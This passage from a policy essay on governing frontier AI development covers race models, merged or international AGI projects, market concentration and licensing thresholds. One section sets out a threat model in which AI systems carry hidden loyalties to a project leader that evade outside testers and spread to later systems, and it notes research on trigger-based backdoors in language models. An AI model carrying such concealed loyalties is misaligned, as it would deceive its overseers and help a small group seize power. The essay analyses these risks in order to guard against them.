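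The paper specifies biometric locks but no voting rule, so it is unclear how members would decide to stop a training run or remove a director. It also sets aside whether states would ever agree. Its main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. The manufacturers of those chemicals had a substitute to sell, but nobody has yet built a powerful AI that is provably safe.

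A looser version would have several governments, mainly democracies, oversee one project. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, tentatively calls this the most desirable feasible option. Compared with a project led by the United Nations, such a project would make fewer concessions to authoritarian states and avoid deadlock in the Security Council. But it would have less legitimacy and would probably leave China out, which could lead to a race or a conflict. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this research as unfinished, with no current plans to continue it.

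### The four side by side

| | Competing companies | One national project | Allied partnership | International monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it do the work? | Yes, while they can afford it | Probably, if it gets the companies' staff and chips | Probably, but members must first agree on terms | Unknown; it needs a treaty and a new kind of AI |
| What pushes it to cut corners? | Rivals, investors and limited cash | Fear of foreign rivals | Fear of foreign rivals, eased by a longer lead | Little, if everyone else obeys the ban |
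| Who can stop it? | Regulators and courts, where the law allows | The president, or Congress if it knows enough | Mainly the US government; allies can leave | Member states, under rules nobody has written |
| How well can it guard the weights? | Poorly in 2024; better if governments insist | Potentially best | Nearly as well, with more people to watch | Strictly on paper, with staff from many countries |
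| What could its leaders do with the result? | Gain wealth and influence, with rivals to check them | Combine the best AI with the power of the state | The same, with allies watching | Control the only advanced AI in the world |

Belfield made a similar comparison of the first three, ranking them on seven qualities. The allied partnership came first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, freedom from racing and resistance to misuse. It came second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. Belfield makes clear that these are his own judgements, and a ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are. Feasibility also differs from the other qualities, because the partnership's advantages count for nothing if the allies never agree.

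Much of the case for any merger depends on the second row. If rivalry between developers is the main source of danger, having fewer developers should help.

### When caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a rivalry. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

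Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.6. Its rival has a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.8. The rival wins despite being less capable and less careful, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

How much a team will risk depends on how much it minds a rival winning. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Each team then picks the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others pick. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

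The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose there are *n* teams, all with safety *s*, and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But if it wins anyway, which happens one time in *n*, the chance of disaster is now higher by *ε*. The gain equals the loss when

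*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams or enmity lowers *s*. A larger *µ* raises it, because differences in ability then decide more of the race and a team gains less by skimping.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, since they have the least chance of winning otherwise. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the risk depends only on the gap between the top two. A leader that is far ahead can be careful, but if a rival is close behind, the leader has to lower its safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to gamble.

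The paper plots its results as graphs. Putting *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 into its formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes things worse here, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They thought the first row roughly described AI researchers in 2013, who didn't know how hard the problem was. Developers now publish their benchmark scores within hours of a launch, so the third row is probably the better guide.

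Reducing enmity helps a good deal. When teams know only their own capability, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 33% to 19% for two teams and from 67% to 44% for five. Reducing the number of teams usually helps too, but not always. When ability matters much more than risk-taking (*µ* = 10, with *e* back at 1), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

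Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. The direction of the result also depends on the model's strong assumptions: precautions always slow a team down, so customers never prefer a safer product and safety research never produces a better AI; there is only one prize; only the winner's AI can cause a disaster; and no regulator can step in. The case for having fewer teams would be weaker if precautions did not always slow teams down or if a regulator could step in. It would be stronger if the losing teams' AI could also cause disasters.

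The model also covers only one kind of failure. In it, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety and face no risk. The model leaves out incompetence and the possibility that the winner builds exactly what it wanted and uses it against everyone else.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues, with little confidence, against merging Western AGI projects into one. A merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the single project might still compete. Regulation could also slow the race without a merger, and rivalry gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

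Pooling all Western chips in one project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. It might lengthen the American lead and leave time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model weights or blockading Taiwan, and a larger bureaucracy might waste the advantage in chips. A project that politicians had promoted as a way to beat China would also be hard to pause when a pause mattered most.

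On security, a single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it is also a more valuable target and could provoke more serious attacks. Forethought judges that a merger would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and minor states than from China, which would have the strongest motive to steal them and the means to try.

One argument for a merger, which doesn't depend on racing, is that each separate project is another chance for somebody to build a system nobody can control. If each of five projects had a 5% chance of building such a system, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is about 23%. The real figure would be lower if developers share methods and tend to make the same mistakes. A merged project might also take bigger risks than any of the five would have taken alone.

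Forethought argues against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no competitor to expose its misconduct and less reason to sell its best systems to others. Its designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the model and sell access to it. But the project could later change that policy, whereas companies in a competitive market must sell to survive.

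Forethought's later support for an international project is in some tension with this. The two can be reconciled if several governments would restrain one another, which depends on the voting rules and on who holds the computer chips.

### How a small group could seize power

A coup normally needs many soldiers to obey and many civil servants to keep offices running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI that can outperform the best human experts could remove this protection in three ways.

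First, a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Second, the head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that they appeared to follow the law while working for that person. Those systems could pass the loyalties on to the next generation as they helped to design it, and the loyalties might eventually reach military equipment. Third, a few people could keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design and political strategy for themselves.

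To show how the three might combine, they imagine a US government project in 2030 under a scientist called Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work, so he has them build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system. Outside testers can't find it because their own AI is not advanced enough. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

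The story is invented, and it requires AI far beyond today's. One part has some experimental support, since researchers have trained language models to behave normally until a particular signal appears and then act differently. Davidson and colleagues consider such behaviour much cruder than flexibly pursuing somebody's interests over years. They don't estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup, and their case for precautions doesn't depend on that number being large.

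If only one project built general AI, hidden loyalties in its systems would be harder to detect and could do more damage. No outsider would understand the technology well enough to audit it. The army and the government would depend on one supplier, so one hidden loyalty could affect every AI system they used. With several projects of similar ability, AI from one developer could monitor AI from another.

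But having several projects is only a partial defence. Company executives could attempt the same thing, and one of today's rivals may pull ahead. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's own forecast, which gives a 40% chance that AI would make three years' progress in the first four months after it fully automates AI research. A developer with a four-month lead could then get so far ahead that the others could no longer check it. If that forecast is right, a government can't rely on competition alone and needs its own inspectors inside every leading developer.

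If a government merges the projects, they recommend that it use private partners instead of nationalising them, and let several organisations sell access to the model. They want legislators, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee the merged project, and no official to be able to direct it alone. They also propose that the legislature approve senior appointments. The Manhattan Project would not have met most of these conditions.

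For now, the case for merging the developers is weak. A merger would mainly offer better security and less haste, and a government can get much of both by setting the same strict rules for every company. The case would be stronger if companies could no longer afford the work, or if regulation failed to slow them down. Even then, a project shared among allied countries looks safer than a national one, provided the allies get real power over decisions.

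### Whether company form changes conduct

If companies keep doing the work, their legal form might still make some of them more trustworthy. OpenAI is the longest test of this idea. It began in 2015 as a non-profit that called itself "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any careful, like-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. In the race model, this would remove a team, although OpenAI would itself judge whether the condition had been met.

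OpenAI's non-profit was running short of money, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company underneath it that could take investment. The earliest investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit, whose board kept control of the company.

The board used that control in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered him a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Many of them also stood to lose money, because the dismissal put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the dismissal failed because the employees who made the company valuable could leave.

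In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation and leave the non-profit as a shareholder without control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control.

The new structure took effect that October and removed the cap on investors' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It also received the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general secured terms that require directors to consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, and that allow a Foundation committee to halt the release of a model. At first, however, nearly all the Foundation's directors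 also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

OpenAI's legal form did affect its conduct in this case, because charity law gave two state officials power over the company that they don't have over Meta or xAI. Decisions about particular models are much harder to trace to non-profit control. The Hugging Face break-in happened under the new structure, so having a foundation in charge doesn't rule out a serious failure, though another kind of company might have done no better.

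A public benefit corporation without a foundation above it has weaker outside supervision. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. Owners can also give up this legal status, as happened in 2024 when xAI stopped being a Nevada benefit corporation.

Anthropic has added a trust whose members own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. This protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit, but a large enough majority of shareholders can rewrite the trust's rules. The list of unkept promises that Sanders's office drew up includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which have three different legal structures. If his office is right about all three, commercial pressure has affected their conduct more than legal structure has.

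Meta is the clearest case of founder control, since Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. He could halt a training run even if every other investor objected, which the directors of most companies would hesitate to do. The other shareholders also could not outvote him if he wanted to go faster.

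## How concentrated the means are in a few firms

Whatever its legal form, a developer needs chips, data centres to house them, a great deal of money, and people who know how to train a large model. Few organisations can get all of these, which affects how many applicants a licensing authority would have and how easily it could turn one down.

### Chips, data centres and the cloud

One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Other companies design the chips that TSMC makes. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest.

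There are also few large buyers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks what goes into AI development, estimates that five companies known in the industry as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch based these estimates on company disclosures and analysts' work.

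Companies that own chips often rent them to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. The hyperscalers also use their chips to choose advertisements, rank posts and serve thousands of other customers.

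Much of the world's AI computing power therefore lies outside the leading laboratories, though Epoch AI expects that their share may grow quickly. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. If each of the 100,000 newer chips that trained GPT-6 Astra does the work of two or three H100s, that cluster amounts to less than 2% of the stock. A newcomer would need only a small share of the world's chips to train a frontier model, but it would have to find a supplier willing to commit a very large number of them for months.

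Data centres are harder to measure firm by firm. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but that count includes small sites that have nothing to do with AI, so power is a better guide. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI data centres can draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at peak demand. The 5-gigawatt site that Belfield expects the largest training runs to need by 2030 would equal about a sixth of that capacity.

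### Capital

The four biggest spenders put over $210 billion into capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to the industry analyst Charles Fitzgerald (2026). His *Follow the CAPEX* also gives the companies' plans for the whole year.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
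| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Some of this spending pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, so the total overstates what the companies spend on AI. But the total is rising fast, and in June Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected over $1 trillion for 2027.

Even these companies are starting to strain financially. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, Amazon, Google and Meta together had $36.4 billion in free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they had spent $45.2 billion more than they took in. Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion. Very few other companies could do this.

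### Researchers and unpublished know-how

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, MIT IDE's introduction to a 2023 *Science* paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, describes how AI research moved from universities to companies. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. They built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Published research shifted much less. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, so university researchers still wrote most of them.

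Companies have since strengthened their lead in models. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 87 came from industry, one came from a university, and the rest came from collaborations and other bodies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Epoch's staff choose which models count as notable. The number of releases is also a poor measure of quality, because a minor update can count as much as a breakthrough.

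Developers have also become more secretive. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and anybody could use it. In 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of their most demanding models. Developers never publish some of their most valuable findings, so the number of papers is a worse guide to who knows how to build these systems than it was in 2020.

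Developers outside the leading firms can still learn some of the necessary skills for themselves. Olmo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer weights than xAI's Grok 4, but Stanford HAI reports that it gets comparable results on several benchmarks, thanks to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. The comparison covers only some benchmarks, but it suggests that skill can partly make up for having fewer chips.

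The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, so an American regulator would have to recruit largely from people whom AI companies already employ or want to hire.

### Putting a number on it

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one giant scores higher than one with the same number of equal firms.

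*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of market share in cloud infrastructure worldwide for the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Oracle | 4 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 |
| CoreWeave | 2 | 4 |
| Salesforce | 2 | 4 |
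| Twelve others | about 1 each | 12 |
| Total | 90 | 1,358 |

Smaller firms hold the remaining 10% and would add only a few points. Dividing 10,000 by 1,358 gives 7.4, so the market is about as concentrated as one with seven equal firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, so by this measure cloud computing is not highly concentrated.

The concentration score depends heavily on which market one measures. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy's estimate that AI services make up only about a third of cloud spending, and firms' shares of AI services may differ from their shares of the whole cloud market. Scores are much higher further up the supply chain. Nvidia's 60% share of AI computing power alone contributes 3,600 points. If TSMC makes at least 90% of leading AI chips, it contributes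 at least 8,100.

### What the index leaves out

The cloud market seems to have become less concentrated over the past year. Amazon's share fell by three percentage points, and Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. But the concentration index counts Anthropic as an independent rival of Amazon and Google, although both own part of it and together they rent it most of its computing power. Counting Anthropic as part of Amazon would raise the index by only 104 points, because the index measures the size of firms and not the contracts between them.

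The best public account of these contracts is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency. The FTC used its legal power to demand internal documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. The report describes three partnerships, in which Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

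Much of the money that cloud companies invest in AI developers comes back to them as spending on their services. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, and the Google commitment is more than Google had invested. FTC staff call this circular spending. It reduces the investor's risk, and one cloud company noted in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the equipment to somebody else or use it itself.

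At least one investor also had a right to be consulted, and Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. At least one developer had to offer models on its partner's cloud that were as good as those it sold directly, so it couldn't launch a new model on its own first. Several agreements gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, in some cases with rights to test or sell it. All three cloud companies also build their own models, and FTC staff were concerned that the companies could use what they learned to compete with their partners. Staff also thought the contracts might make it costly for a developer to change suppliers, and might give a cloud company a reason to withhold chips from its partner's rivals.

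The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and they had documents only up to September 2024. Some terms have changed since. For example, Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, agreed with part of the report and dissented from part in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

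These contracts complicate licensing, because an investor with rights to a developer's technology might be able to carry on the same work after a government withdrew the developer's licence. A licensing authority would therefore have to ask each applicant who else can use its models, and extend the licence conditions to those companies.

### Easier to watch, harder to refuse

Oversight is easier when there are few firms. Inspectors could visit every company in the capital-spending table in a week. A government could also require the five hyperscalers to report any customer that rents enough chips for a frontier training run, which would reveal most such runs without the government having to find the developers itself. Nvidia's order book would also help, because its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

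When the inspectors find something wrong, they may have to rely on the company's own engineers to explain it, because few people elsewhere have trained a model of that size. The government may not dare to act on what they find, because banks, hospitals and transport systems run on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Acting could also hurt investors. The four big spenders lost almost $900 billion in market value after their latest quarterly reports, according to Finance.ua, and a minister who refused one of them a licence would have to expect a similar fall.

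This is the problem of banks that are too big to fail, though it is less severe here in one way. A bank's dangerous loans and its customers' deposits are on the same balance sheet, whereas Google could stop training its next Gemini model and keep its cloud running. OpenAI would find that harder, since it has no large business apart from its models, but even it could keep selling its existing models while a regulator withheld permission for the next one.

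Refusal is also easier when customers can go elsewhere. If three developers offer similar models, a regulator can suspend one and leave users with two, but suspending a sole developer would deprive hospitals and government departments of a service they rely on. A regulator that wants to be able to refuse therefore has reason to want several licensed developers, even though the race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that more competitors usually means more haste. I think three or four developers would give the regulator enough alternatives, and that is about as many as the frontier can support anyway.

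### Does licensing protect the incumbents?

Opponents of licensing often say that it would help the companies it is supposed to restrain. Suppose a licence costs every developer $10 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork. That is 10% of the budget of a company that spends $100 million a year, but only 0.1% for one that spends $10 billion, so the larger company might be happy to support the rule.

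Waiting for a decision could cost more than the paperwork. If the smaller company has to pay its staff and rent its chips for six months while officials consider its application, it spends $50 million with nothing to sell. The larger company can give its engineers and chips other work in the meantime. A short, fixed deadline for decisions might help newcomers more than a lower fee would.

The entrenchment argument is much stronger for companies well below the frontier, which could afford to build their models but not to run a compliance department. At the frontier, a company with $100 million couldn't build a model even if the licence were free. Dario Amodei, quoted in the FTC staff report, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The $10 million would be 1% of the cost of a $1 billion model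 and at most 0.2% of the cost of the later ones.

A law can exempt smaller companies, or it can tier the duties by size, so that a small developer only has to register while a large one faces inspections and has to wait for approval. The drawback of tiers is that they give a company just below a threshold a reason to stay there. If compliance instead cost every company 1% of its spending, the smaller company would pay $1 million and the larger one $100 million, and the objection that fixed costs burden small companies more would no longer apply.

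It would not remove every advantage that licensing can give incumbents, who can afford lobbyists, can supply the experts who write the tests, and already know the officials. Jayapal's plan to have Congress itself charter the larger companies seems especially likely to favour incumbents, since a newcomer would need political support in Congress as well as a sound application. No major jurisdiction licenses frontier training, so nobody can measure how large these effects would be.

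### Public computing, competition law and access duties

Governments could try to spread the means more widely, for example by buying computing power and giving researchers time on it. A US task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, with a public research cloud and public datasets, and Canada already runs a national computing platform for academics. Ahmed and his co-authors found that demand for the Canadian platform's AI chips had grown 25-fold since 2013, and that the platform could meet only a fifth of that demand.

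No plausible programme would let universities match the companies. American civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion, and a single frontier model may now cost several times what those agencies had for the year. Ahmed and his co-authors wanted only enough capacity for academics to audit commercial models or build alternatives in the public interest. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so auditing is affordable. The work would also train people whom a regulator could later hire, which may be public computing's most useful contribution to a licensing scheme.

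Competition law offers another remedy. Brookings, an American think tank, warns that concentration could bring the usual harms of monopoly, including less competition in research. Authorities could strike down exclusive contracts or block a cloud company from buying its AI partner outright, which the partnerships leave open. But they could not make training cheap, and few firms will compete if one model costs $10 billion, however strictly officials enforce the law. Competition law can also hinder safety. If the leading developers agreed to slow down, as Amodei wants, they would risk prosecution as a cartel unless the government exempted them.

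An access duty would address the FTC staff's concern about chips more directly. It would require a cloud company to serve its partner's rivals on the same terms as its partner, as telephone regulators have made network owners carry their competitors' calls. When chips are scarce, someone would have to decide who goes first, and the regulator would need to see private discounts to know whether the terms were the same. A duty to serve everybody would also conflict with a duty to refuse unlicensed training runs. Limiting the access duty to licensed developers would remove that conflict. A licence would then help a careful newcomer get chips, contrary to the entrenchment argument.

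Access duties can also apply to models. A developer could be required to let approved researchers study a closed model at the developer's premises or through a secure connection. That would spread some of the expertise without releasing the weights.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights does the most to reduce dependence on a few firms, because no supplier can then raise the price or cut users off. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there. A small country can use the model without depending on an American company's goodwill, and independent researchers can look for faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose.

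Users of open models don't give up much capability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, so the lag in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

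But open weights spread the finished model much more than the means of making one. Somebody still has to pay for the training run, and the developer can keep its next model closed, as Meta did when it moved from its open Llama models to Muse Spark. People who rely on open models therefore depend on a few companies continuing to release them, whether out of generosity or for commercial reasons.

The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. When a company finds that people are using its closed model to attack computer networks, it can close their accounts and correct the fault. With an open model, it can publish a safer version, but the old copies still work, and users with some skill can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Withdrawing the developer's licence would punish the developer but wouldn't affect those copies. For the most dangerous abilities,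 such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, one mistaken release could do permanent harm.

How much harm a release adds depends on what people can already download. If a comparable open model exists, forbidding another achieves little, so the first release at each new level of ability matters most. Because open models lag behind closed ones, regulators could watch how people use and misuse a closed model for several months before deciding whether anyone may publish weights of similar ability. Software companies could use the same months to fix weaknesses found using the closed model.

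Four months is a short time for that. A national rule would also bind only developers within the government's jurisdiction. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their models' weights, and Americans can download them. The US government could forbid American companies to use those models, but it would have trouble stopping a criminal who already had a copy. A limit on open release would work much better if China adopted it too.

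## Where to set the line above which permission is needed

A licensing law has to separate the developers that need permission from the students, start-ups and hospitals that don't. Legislators usually choose something measurable and apply the law to anyone above a threshold. American law, for example, supervises banks with at least $250 billion in assets more strictly than smaller ones. Because risk rises gradually, any threshold will cover some harmless developers and miss some dangerous ones.

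In September 2024, the month he vetoed Senate Bill 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on governing AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups might set its threshold by staff numbers or revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse might set it by what a model can do. The report then considers how early anyone can determine the figure, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. Outside verification matters because companies left to judge whether a law covers them may well conclude that it doesn't.

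Applied to the main candidates, the questions about timing and verification give roughly these answers:

| Possible trigger | When the figure becomes available | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | The owner of the data centre |
| Spending or revenue | Plans beforehand, totals afterwards | Auditors and tax authorities |
| Tested capability | Mostly after training | Outside testers with access to the model |
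| Internal use | When staff start to use the model | Inspectors and employees |
| Public release | On release | Anyone |

The middle column matters most for a licence, because a government can't make developers get permission before training if the trigger is a test score that doesn't exist until training is over.

### Training compute

Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run with a simple approximation:

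training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

*N* is the number of active parameters, the weights that the model uses to process each token (a fragment of text). Some models use only some of their weights for each token, so *N* can be much smaller than the total number of weights. *D* is the number of tokens on which the model trains. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the software calculates how to adjust the weights.

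A model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

This is above the European Union's line of 10^25 and below the line of 10^26 in the leading American bills. If the developer doubled both the model's size and the amount of text, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, still just short of the American line.

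Compute suits a licensing law because a developer has to budget for it before training starts, and a cloud company can tell officials how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Officials would need those records because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the figures that go into the formula. They could instead multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. At the rate of 10^15 operations a second per chip used earlier for Aguirre's cap, 100,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations in 28 hours and 10^26 in less than 12 days, so both thresholds are far below what the largest clusters can now do.

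### Why compute has become a weaker guide

The formula fits the main training run, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers now add much reinforcement learning afterwards. The model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and further training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that when compute thresholds first appeared, people assumed the main run took about 99% of training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that the later stages took 10 to 20%, and many expected that share to grow.

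These later stages can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained in this way to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the line in Senate Bill 1047. If reinforcement learning made up 20% of the total compute for the model in the example above, the total would still be only 3 × 10^25.

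Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to define. A model may write thousands of attempts that the developer throws away, and generating them takes computing power without changing any weights. A law would have to settle whether to count the computing power used for those attempts, for text that one model writes to train another, and for runs that crash and restart. If states gave different answers, the same model could need permission in one state but not in another.

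Better algorithms also weaken the measure. If they halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model while staying well below the line.

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does after training. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the model in the example would use 4 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 4 × 10^17 if it worked on a problem for a million tokens. It will often do better with the extra computation, and many copies working together may do better still, but its training total stays at 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

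A developer can avoid the rule by stopping training just below the line or by training a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. As chips get cheaper, the line will also catch more companies whose models are no longer at the frontier. A regulator would then have reason to raise the line to spare those companies and to lower it to catch efficient but dangerous models, and no single number can do both. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should never be the only test, and that it may work best as an easy way to pick out developers to examine more closely.

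### Tested capability

A regulator could instead test for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping someone make a pathogen. American product-safety law similarly requires laboratories to measure the lead in children's toys. Testing for abilities would require permission for a small model with a dangerous skill but not for a large harmless one, and outside testers could repeat the measurements.

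Tests of a model's abilities give results late, and the danger may arise while the model is still training, when those abilities are hardest to assess. Testers also disagree about which results should cause alarm, and a model's score depends on the tools and time they give it. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models were harder to oversee.

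Testing models one at a time can also miss dangers that come from using them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own tests, but the two could be dangerous in combination.

Their most important objection is that if the law applies only once a developer discovers a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A government can fix this by requiring tests from every developer above some other threshold, but that threshold then decides who comes under the law. Capability is therefore a better basis for setting the conditions of a permit than for deciding who has to apply. There is still a case for letting a regulator apply the law to any developer whose model clearly shows a dangerous ability, whatever its size, and Ball and Ramakrishnan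 are cautiously open to this.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that spend heavily on frontier AI. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on it last year or plans to this year. They don't commit to that figure, or to particular duties for the companies it would cover.

Their case begins with organisational failures that no rule about models would address. A foreign spy might steal a training method, a disloyal employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or the directors might quietly abolish a committee meant to restrain them. A company might also use a model to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends on the people and systems around the model.

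They compare AI with banking and medicines. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so governments supervise the bank itself. AI services are more like banking, because developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new ways around their safeguards.

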